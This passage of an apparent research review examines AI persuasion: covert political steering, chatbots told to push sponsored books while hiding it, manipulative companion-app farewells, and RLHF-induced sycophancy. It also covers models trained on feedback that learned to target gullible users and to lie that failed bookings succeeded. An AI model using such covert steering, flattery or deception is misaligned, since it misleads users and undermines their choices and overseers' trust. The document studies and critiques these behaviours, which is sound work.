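Commercial chatbots show a similar pattern. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Politics, public policy and social issues, broadly defined, came up in 5.75%. People who raise politics are also likely to be the most engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

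How rarely the argument came up explains only part of the weak result. If the extra 51% of people who heard it because of the hidden instruction had moved as far as people in the overt conversation, the group's average would have shifted by 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD, instead of 0.034 SD. Missing exposure therefore cut the effect by about half, but the bigger obstacle in this experiment was the weak response of people who heard the argument, which cut the remainder by about four-fifths.

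The covert message was probably too slight to persuade many people. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named a basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical overt one. This fits the finding that chatbots persuade by supplying a lot of information. The wording was also sometimes weak, since arguments against a basic income often began by acknowledging its benefits.

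Fading over time also seems to explain part of the difference. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing it was 0.14 SD, twice the figure for the whole sample. These people were not a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even this larger effect was about two-fifths of the effect of the overt conversation.

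Repetition did not appear to make up for short messages, since the users with the most openings changed their views no more than the rest. But that estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive, because its confidence interval includes a doubling of the effect with a one-standard-deviation increase in predicted openings.

### The cost of being noticed

A provider could solve the reception problem by having its chatbot raise a subject whether or not it fits. Grok did this with South Africa in May 2025, and users who had asked about baseball could see that something was wrong. Velez and colleagues therefore told their chatbot to wait for a natural opening, and during the experiment their software removed closing paragraphs in which the mention looked forced.

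Even so, people in the covert group were more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it, by 0.11 SD in each case. These differences are small, and the group trusted the service about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But all participants were paid for regular use, which could have hidden a drop in use that would occur with a commercial product.

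Users would probably like a chatbot less if it pushed harder. The researchers took 437 opening messages from covert conversations and generated a new reply to each under the overt instruction. A model trained to predict which answers users prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher. When the overt reply did not mention a basic income, the difference disappeared. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason to keep its persuasion weak. Any outsider could also detect such a change by asking the chatbot the same questions before and after.

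### Do survey experiments exaggerate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Two sceptical essays make a similar case using other evidence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots are persuasive but argues that getting someone's attention is much harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. Generating the text costs almost nothing, but the cost of finding an audience cancels out most of the saving.

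In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds hardly any results from outside the laboratory. One campaign in the 2026 midterms reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its texting chatbot, and that between 10% and 20% of those stayed in contact for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 longer exchanges for every 100,000 voters targeted. The campaign sends the first message, so the bot does not have to wait for a voter to raise politics, but it does need the voter to reply. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), these bots can hold personalised conversations with thousands of people at once and record what each voter wants.

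Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it from Republicans, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Most of this money went to one-way advertising, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of conversations. Republicans might also have done worse without the advertisements, and a shift of one percentage point would be too small to distinguish from other causes of polling error. Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, in which none of the five campaigns gained a real audience. That report dates from 2024, and models have become considerably more persuasive since.

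Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI probably does not yet beat professionals in the wider world, but stresses that nobody can measure this well. Persuasion in the broad sense includes building relationships, capturing attention and making an idea seem normal, and a ten-minute debate about housing policy doesn't test any of these.

The covert experiment may instead understate what a determined provider could do. The researchers deliberately kept their instruction mild and influenced the chatbot only by adding text to its standing instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues' gains from post-training suggest that a company could make each mention more effective. A provider could also have the chatbot draw on biased sources, which would put the slant in the search results rather than in the chatbot's arguments. Velez and colleagues acknowledge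 both possibilities, and add that participants may have been on their guard because they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

A provider could also promote a general political outlook instead of one policy. If 5.75% of conversations involve politics in the broad sense, someone who talks to a chatbot ten times a week would give the provider a chance to do this about every twelve days, assuming that such conversations are evenly spread. Many users would provide far fewer chances. Auditors would also have more chances to detect a slant that covered many topics. Voters hold firmer opinions on the main party disputes than on a basic income, so Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues.

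It is less clear whether heavier use makes people easier to persuade. In the field experiment, the estimated effect was larger among the heaviest users. It was also larger among people who trusted the service (0.060 SD) than among those who did not (0.021 SD), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Costello and colleagues found that in conversations about conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI more changed their views more, but frequent users of AI changed theirs less. If use builds both trust and resistance, years of daily use could make people easier or harder to persuade.

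Velez and colleagues note that even an effect this small could decide a close election, and a provider with hundreds of millions of users would not need to reach many of them more than once. But the effect would have to last until polling day. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small, so it is unknown whether the 0.034 SD effect would have lasted another month.

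## Commercial steering and nudges in conversation

Covert arguments about a basic income persuaded few people, partly because the subject seldom came up. Shoppers raise the subject themselves when they ask an assistant for a good novel or a reliable washing machine, and they often have no firm opinion about which one to buy. The assistant must name some products and leave out others, so it influences the choice even if nobody has told it to sell anything.

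### Steering without arguing

An assistant asked about washing machines may name five models out of several hundred, and few people will look for others. The model at the top of the list has an advantage over the one at the bottom. If the assistant can place the order, it may select a delivery speed or an extended warranty by default. It can describe the same machine as £80 more expensive than its rival or as cheaper to run, and both descriptions may be true. It can suggest home insurance just after the user has mentioned a flood. It can also end each reply with an offer to do something more, which keeps the conversation going and gives it more chances to recommend things.

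*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) describes nudges that software personalises and keeps adjusting. Yeung's example of an ordinary nudge is a speed hump, which is the same for every driver and slows down ambulances too. Google Maps, by contrast, suggests a route that drivers are free to ignore, and if they do, it works out a new one from the car's position and live traffic. A hypernudge like this changes with the person's behaviour and with trends across all users. It also sends data back to its designer, who can use them for other purposes.

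Yeung wrote about search engines and recommendation systems, which mostly have to infer what people want from their clicks. Users tell a chatbot their budget, their worries and what they disliked about the last thing they bought. She calls hypernudges extremely powerful, but her argument is legal and philosophical, and she doesn't measure their effects. Trials of ordinary nudges are a reason not to assume that hypernudges have large effects.

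### How well ordinary nudges work

In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined results from more than 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 SD. But journals publish successful trials more readily than failures, so averages of published results tend to be too high. In a reply titled *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that corrects for this bias. The average fell to 0.04 SD, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. Effects still varied a good deal between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average effect is close to zero.

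*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids the problem of missing studies by using the full records of two American nudge units (teams that test nudges for government agencies), which include unpublished trials. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a set of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

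A reasonable first guess is therefore that a single AI nudge shifts behaviour by a percentage point or two, and small published experiments that report much larger effects deserve suspicion. That guess may be too low for a mature product, because a company with millions of users can test thousands of versions of a reply and keep the ones that sell, whereas the government units usually tested a few versions of a letter or an email. It is less clear how much personalisation would help, since it added little in the British experiments on political persuasion. An assistant also writes the description of every option, which gives it an advantage that has little to do with nudging.

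### An experiment with sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how much that advantage matters. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks and asked each to choose one of 5,495 Kindle titles to receive after the study. Their software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

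Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books moved to the top. The rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which showed recommendations in a row that users could swipe through. The chatbot had four versions. The first put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The second had instructions to persuade people to pick the sponsored books. In the third, participants were also warned that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label next to each of them. The fourth had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

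| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Compared with that baseline, putting sponsored books first in the chat changed about 7 choices in 100, a result not reliably different from the search page's. Instructing the models to persuade changed about 41 in 100. The five models did not differ significantly from one another.

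The finding that persuasion "nearly triples" the rate compared with search is less impressive than it sounds, because placement on the search page had no detectable effect. Almost anything that worked would have compared well with it.

### What the chatbots did to sell the books

Salvi and colleagues coded the tactics in 1,207 conversations with the persuasive versions. When told simply to persuade, the models used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and hardly any of the others. They were 65 percentage points more likely to link a sponsored book to the user's tastes, and 43 points more likely to make claims about its reputation that the catalogue could not confirm. Demonstrably false praise was rare, and 3 points more likely for sponsored books.

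The models also described unsponsored books less favourably. They were 55 percentage points more likely to attach a caveat or warning to an unsponsored book than to a sponsored one, and 42 points more likely to give it a flat description with no reason to read it. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

Underselling seems to have been the more effective half of the technique. In the statistical model, conversations in which the AI attached caveats only to unsponsored books were about 21 points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than those in which it spread caveats evenly. The figure was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for links to the user's tastes. These are associations, because the AI models chose their tactics in response to each reader, and some readers may have been both easier to persuade and easier to tailor a pitch to. A reviewer who checked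 the transcripts for false statements would have missed most of this, because a caveat about a slow first chapter may be accurate. The bias appears only when someone compares how the AI treated all the books.

### How rarely people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering, and those who had could name the books they thought the system favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of each participant's named books that were sponsored, averaged over all participants, with zero for those who reported no bias. A score of 35.1% therefore does not mean that 35.1% of participants found all the sponsored books.

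Most of the failures came at the first step, noticing any bias. Only 22% of people with the openly persuasive chatbot reported bias, but about 80% of the books they then named were sponsored. When the chatbot hid its intent, 15% reported bias, and about 68% of the books they named were sponsored. Hiding the intent also cut the share of sponsored choices by 20 percentage points. The models hid it by toning down their sales talk and describing unsponsored books more fully.

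The question may partly explain the low score with explicit labels. Someone who saw the word "Sponsored" and took it for ordinary advertising could reasonably answer that they had noticed no bias, and would score zero. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the label but did not connect it to the chatbot's advice.

It's also too early to conclude that labels do nothing. The labels and warning together were associated with a drop of 5.7 points in sponsored choices. This was not statistically significant, but the standard errors are consistent with a true drop of about 12 points. The labelled version ran in February 2026, two weeks after the unlabelled one and with separately recruited participants, so the comparison is weaker than one within a single randomised trial. More than half of the people who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book, so labels of this sort do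 not remove the influence.

### Whether the steered readers lost anything

Participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the version, and no difference between versions was statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots created genuine conviction. Another explanation is that readers probably lost very little by taking a sponsored book instead of another, since the sponsored books were selected at random from titles that matched the request. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a difference of six or seven percentage points.

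When participants learned which books were sponsored and could choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points (roughly one in seven of those who had kept it) in each persuasive version, compared with 1.2 points on the search page. Some people evidently objected to the steering itself, which is closer to what earlier sections called process harm than to a bad purchase.

Nobody in this experiment spent their own money, and the researchers asked people not to look up the books elsewhere. Someone buying a washing machine would probably check the price and might read a review. But a real seller would match products to customers instead of promoting them at random, and might persuade more of them. Because the session lasted only about 11 minutes, the experiment cannot show whether a year of such recommendations would make people more trusting or more suspicious.

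### Making it harder to leave

Some products profit from the user's time as well as from purchases. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined how companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend or partner, respond when a user says goodbye. They had a GPT model play the user until the app had replied four times, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the response. They collected 200 responses from each of six apps and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some responses complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others pressed the user with questions, ignored the farewell, or described physically holding the user back.

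Manipulative tactics appeared in about 40% of farewells in the five companion apps that used them. The sixth app, Flourish, used none, so a companion app can evidently work without them. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, partly because people usually stop typing once they have said goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not, so it is hard to count the extra time as a benefit to the user.

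The tactics carry a commercial risk. De Freitas and colleagues found that they also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app or criticise it to others. The study tested short conversations, and people who have grown attached to a companion may respond differently. An ordinary assistant that ends by offering to compare prices also prolongs the session, but the offer may be useful and is easy to ignore, so the results for companion apps don't apply to it.

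### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, now carries advertising. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ads began on 9 February 2026 for adults in the United States on the Free tier and the cheapest paid tier, Go. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the company was extending them to 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising income at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August, which is only about a dollar a year for each weekly user.

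ChatGPT's advertisements differ from the persuasive chatbots in the book experiment. OpenAI states that the advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that they are labelled and shown separately from them. It does not show them to users it believes are under 18, or next to conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Advertisers do not see the chats. Users can turn off personalisation, and those on the Free tier can opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer messages.

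OpenAI matches advertisements to the current topic, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to advertisements. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), an article from EconoTimes, describes a language model that interprets the chat and proposes advertisements, in a system separate from the one that writes the reply. According to OpenAI, advertisers in most campaigns now pay by the click or use bidding that optimises for an outcome they want. An advertisement that responds to what someone has just confided, and is selected using results from other users, fits Yeung's description of a hypernudge fairly well, even though it appears outside the answer.

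Google is moving in the same direction. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, reports that Google has tested advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, and that Google DeepMind is hiring a director of engineering to develop them for the Gemini app. The job involves using several messages in a chat to match users with relevant advertisements. Dergarabedian (2026), in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*, reports that Google changed the job's title but not its duties after The Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked about the listing. The listing is evidence of Google's plans, which may change.

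The separation between advertisements and answers keeps the 61% figure from applying to ChatGPT, but it is a company policy under commercial pressure. OpenAI says it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. This need not mean paid recommendations inside answers, but it leaves room for formats that are harder to tell apart from answers. The company also reports that its measures of trust have stayed strong as advertising has expanded. That is somewhat reassuring, but participants in the book experiment were also satisfied with the chatbots that steered them.

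### A small overpayment, many times over

Suppose an assistant did favour products that paid for promotion. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that 20% of ChatGPT's billion weekly users show "commercial intent", which gives 200 million possible shoppers. The other inputs are assumptions. Each shopper makes 12 purchases a year on the assistant's advice, and pays $2 too much whenever steering changes the choice. The yearly loss is then

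loss = shoppers × purchases × share of choices changed × overpayment

The share of choices changed is the most uncertain input, so the table tries three values borrowed from the evidence above.

| Share of choices changed | Loss per shopper per year | Total loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4%, as for an average government nudge | $0.34 | $67 million |
| 7%, as for putting sponsored books first | $1.68 | $336 million |
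| 41%, as for a chatbot told to persuade | $9.84 | $2.0 billion |

In the middle row, the average overpayment is 14 cents per purchase. No customer would notice that, and few would complain if they did. If the amounts people spend typically vary by $10 (another assumption), a trial would need about 80,000 purchases in each group to have a good chance of detecting the overpayment. A large platform has records of that many purchases, but an outside researcher usually doesn't.

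The table describes a hypothetical assistant whose answers are biased, and the $2 is a guess, so it is not an estimate of what ChatGPT's advertisements cost anyone. Most of an overpayment goes to the seller, so shoppers lose more than society as a whole does. But when steering leads people to buy something that suits them worse or that they didn't need, there is real waste, which the price alone would not reveal.

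### Competition, disclosure and better matching

Shoppers could still be better off with the assistant. In the middle row, it would need to save people more than 14 cents per purchase on average, by finding a cheaper or more suitable product, to leave them better off than shopping without it. That doesn't seem hard to achieve. With a fully persuasive assistant the figure rises to 82 cents, which many assistants might still meet. Modest steering in an otherwise useful product therefore probably isn't a net harm to the average shopper compared with shopping unassisted, though it is still a loss compared with using the same assistant without the bias.

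Competition should push companies towards unbiased assistants, but only if users can tell them from biased ones. In the book experiment most could not, and people rated all the chat versions as more satisfying than the search page. Rivals may compete more successfully on things customers can see, such as a subscription without advertisements or a price comparison from an independent site. Exposing the steering would also help, since some readers turned against their books once they learned of it. Disclosure makes exposure more likely, even if a label next to the product does little to change the choice at the time.

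Better matching is the most promising of the three answers. A relevant advertisement can introduce someone to a product they would not have found, and OpenAI says it first shows the ad most relevant to the chat. But sellers can most easily afford promotion when their margins are high, and high margins often mean high prices. The book experiment assigned sponsorship at random, so it cannot show which tendency is stronger. Its chatbots did not make people more confident that the book suited them, or more likely to expect to read it.

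Advertising also pays for free access, which must be worth far more than $1.68 a year to many users. That is a good argument for labelled advertisements beside an answer, but a weaker one for bias within the answer, unless separate advertisements cannot raise enough money to keep the service free.

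## How training on user approval produces unintended influence

An assistant with no advertisers can still end up steering people, because developers train assistants partly on what users like. The influence comes from a feedback loop. Users give a reply a thumbs-up, choose it over another, or come back the next day. The developer turns these reactions into a score for each reply, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common. After months with the adjusted model, users may want more of what it gives them or hold views it has encouraged, and their new ratings feed the next round of training.

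There is good evidence that models trained on user ratings can learn to agree with people. There is much less evidence that the models then change what people want. That change matters most for slow harm, because without it, training on ratings would only fit the model to what users already want.

### Where sycophancy comes from

The usual way to train an assistant on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the assistant towards replies the reward model scores highly.

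*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported sycophancy in all five of the assistants tested, which are now long out of date. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when users challenged it. To test whether people favoured replies that agreed with the user, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic, labelled each pair on 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people chose. But no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies. When the researchers optimised replies against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

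A slight preference can still have a large effect if training pursues it hard enough. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In a simplified version of their model, all replies that agree with a user's false belief earn one reward and all replies that correct it earn another. If the gap between the two rewards is Δ and the strength of training is β, then

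odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βΔ)

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time. In the standard model, the reward gap Δ is then the logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or 0.20. A model that agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time before training would agree 23% of the time at a training strength of 1, 41% at 5 and 65% at 10. If raters instead preferred the correction 55% of the time, the same training would cut agreement to 8% at a strength of 5 and 3% at 10. Real rewards vary within each kind of reply, so under strong training a few flattering replies with very high scores can increase agreement even if flattering replies score lower on average.

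To test whether reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them all. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

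The people in these comparisons may also be less biased than ordinary users. Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy will be worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a false belief will mistake agreement for accuracy. They have not tested this, but users of consumer chatbots are nearly always rating answers to questions they asked themselves.

Approval isn't the only source of sycophancy, though. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from raw models that have only learned to predict text to finished assistants. Every raw model shifted towards a wrong answer that someone suggested in the question, and shifted more when that person was a professor. Raw models seldom dropped a correct answer because the user objected, but every later version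 did so more often. Some of those later versions had only learned to imitate example answers and had not yet been trained on preferences, so approval can't explain all of this behaviour either. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and other kinds of sycophancy, such as taking someone's side in a quarrel, may have different origins.

One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when users only imply what they believe. The researchers have not yet tried it in training.

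### When changing the user pays better than serving the user

A sycophantic model takes the user's views as they are. A more serious problem arises if the model's behaviour also changes those views. Let p_t stand for a user's preferences at time t, a_t for what the system does, and r for the reward, such as a rating. The system maximises

Σ r(a_t, p_t), where p_(t+1) = f(p_t, a_t)

The function f describes how preferences respond to what the system does. The system can raise the total either by fitting its actions to the user's preferences or by changing those preferences so that they are easier to satisfy, and both count as success under the formula.

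In an invented example, a news assistant can send a reader either a balanced digest or an alarming one. At first the reader rates balanced digests 6 out of 10 and alarming ones 3. But a single alarming digest gives the reader a lasting preference for alarming news, and the reader then rates alarming digests 9 and balanced ones 2.

| Digests counted | Always balanced | Always alarming |
|---|---|---|
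| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 18 | 21 |
| 10 | 60 | 84 |

A system that optimises only for the next rating sends the reader a balanced digest. If it optimises for the next ten ratings, it instead sends a digest that gets a bad first rating but changes the reader in ways that raise later ones. This can happen even though the system has no hidden aim and its overall ratings are excellent.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a system can pick up an incentive to change its own inputs, for instance by altering users' interests or driving some users away, even if its designers meant it to be short-sighted. In the simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best immediate guess is zero for both. A guess above 0.5 for one of them is slightly less accurate now but makes the other easier to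 predict next time. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. The researchers then trained a group of programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these programs did exploit it, because selection rewarded the benefits that had built up between rounds.

The same kind of selection made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further in a simulated recommender system. The researchers had built drift into the simulation, so the result shows only how selection added to it. They also tried rotating the programs between environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier changes. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender simulation. A company adds a selection step much like the one in these experiments if it trains on ratings of single replies but then chooses between finished versions by how many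 users return.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier work, including a 2022 paper by Carroll and others on recommender systems, which argued that a system optimised to satisfy users' future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. The 2024 paper adds a theorem for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences, where a user can switch from the first to the second but not back. If the average reward after the switch is higher than any the system could earn without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the switch.

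Nobody has shown this happening to chatbot users over months. Developers mostly train on ratings of brief exchanges, which don't directly reward a plan whose results come months later. The theorem also depends on f. If people's preferences barely respond to a chatbot, or soon drift back, there is little to gain from changing them. The effects in the persuasion experiments faded, which suggests that this is often true of political opinions.

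### Manipulation aimed at susceptible users

Even training on short exchanges can produce worse behaviour than flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes an experiment that started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and almost always behaved well. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

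Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model learned to encourage simulated users who said they badly wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed and the user could not see the error, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, learned similar behaviour.

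In these first runs every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations that resemble therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-like runs with a group in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and sensible advice to everyone else, even when the notes replaced the word "gullible" with other clues. This is manipulation by the definition used earlier, because it exploits a weakness, although no one had instructed the model to do this.

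An average over all users would hide such behaviour, and standard tests missed it. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. The researchers added examples of safe conduct, up to 75% of the training data, which improved benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harm in the therapy conversations. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but the booking assistant then stopped lying about its failures and learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to catch.

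The experiment can't show how many real people would reward such replies, because the researchers chose how many of the simulated users would. It shows that if such people exist, a model trained on their ratings can learn to identify them. It is also weak evidence about slow change in users, because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and attempts to train over as many as ten were too unstable to make the harm noticeably worse. The model mostly exploited weaknesses that its users already had.

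### The GPT-4o rollback

A milder case occurred in April 2025 with ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, released on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

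The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made the changes together, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

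Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of ability and behaviour looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial with real users (an A/B test), people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released it.

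*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the update was one of several candidates and stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back each day. The New York Times article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the updated model was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. The A/B test resembles the selection step in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, with returning users as the measure of success, although a short trial would mainly measure immediate appeal.

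OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to giving more weight to hands-on testing, announcing subtle updates, and treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B results are good.

Users caught the April update within days because the change was abrupt. They had been less successful at catching an earlier, gradual change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored a version from late March as the standard ChatGPT, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also counted that version among the recent updates that were too sycophantic. Comparing it with the previous release would have made the problem look fixed, even though part of the problem remained in the new baseline.

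### Whether longer-term feedback would help

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. There is evidence that this would correct one error, because first impressions can lead a developer to overestimate how much people will like a friendly model a month later. In the four-week trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, people talked to versions of a model that behaved more like a friend or more like a formal tool. They rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale after the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They never found the friendly versions more helpful.

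Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case with clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the next recommendation less, so a system will choose it when it counts only the next click but not when it counts many. They note that YouTube explored longer time horizons partly for this reason.

The news assistant shows the opposite, because the alarming digest became worthwhile only when the system looked further ahead. A longer horizon gives a system time to influence people in many steps and to recover any approval lost along the way. It exposes harm only if the harm eventually lowers the ratings. People who tire of flattery will correct the system, but people who come to depend on it, or who no longer know what they are missing, may keep rating it highly.

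Making a system optimise only the rating of its current reply doesn't fully solve the problem either, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. If the alarming digest had already changed the reader's taste by the time they rated it, they would give it a 9 instead of a 3, and the system would still send it.

What the developer measures may matter more than how long it waits to measure it. In the four-week trial, the friendly versions became less engaging over time, but people grew sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness rose faster with the friendly versions. A rating of how much people enjoyed the month would have registered the decline, while a count of return visits might have rewarded the attachment. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about time spent, but that it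 also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October of that year set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. People do return to useful products, but counting their returns can't separate usefulness from dependence.

### Which preferences should count

Even a developer that could follow every user for years and measure everything would have to decide which of a person's preferences to satisfy. Which policy is better for ten digests from the news assistant depends on who is judging.

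| Preferences used to judge | Always balanced | Always alarming |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's at the start | 60 | 30 |
| The reader's at each moment | 60 | 84 |
| The reader's at the end | 60 | 90 |

Most people would side with the reader's initial judgement. But the same numbers could describe a pupil who dislikes grammar exercises, does one anyway and comes to enjoy them. In that case, the later judgement seems wiser. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own example, in which a system turns a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist who is glad of the change. They argue that the mathematics alone can't always identify the right standard, because a different story with the same structure can make the influence look welcome.

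"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight standards for judging AI systems that can change people's preferences, and finds fault with all of them. Judging by people's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. For example, a therapy chatbot that learned what a client wanted on the first day might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question. Judging by final preferences lets the system change people in any way that leaves them pleased with the result. Another standard uses the preferences people would have developed without the system. This partly avoids both problems, but it requires knowing what would have happened without the system, and it leaves no room for the system to help people develop better preferences than they would have on their own.

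The most cautious standard permits influence only if every version of the person, changed or unchanged, would consider the result at least as good as having no system at all. That rules out what happened to Bob, and on the numbers above it would also rule out the grammar exercises if the alternative were something the pupil already liked. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without solving this problem. Teachers and therapists change what people want, and we mostly judge them by whether they were honest and whether the person could refuse.

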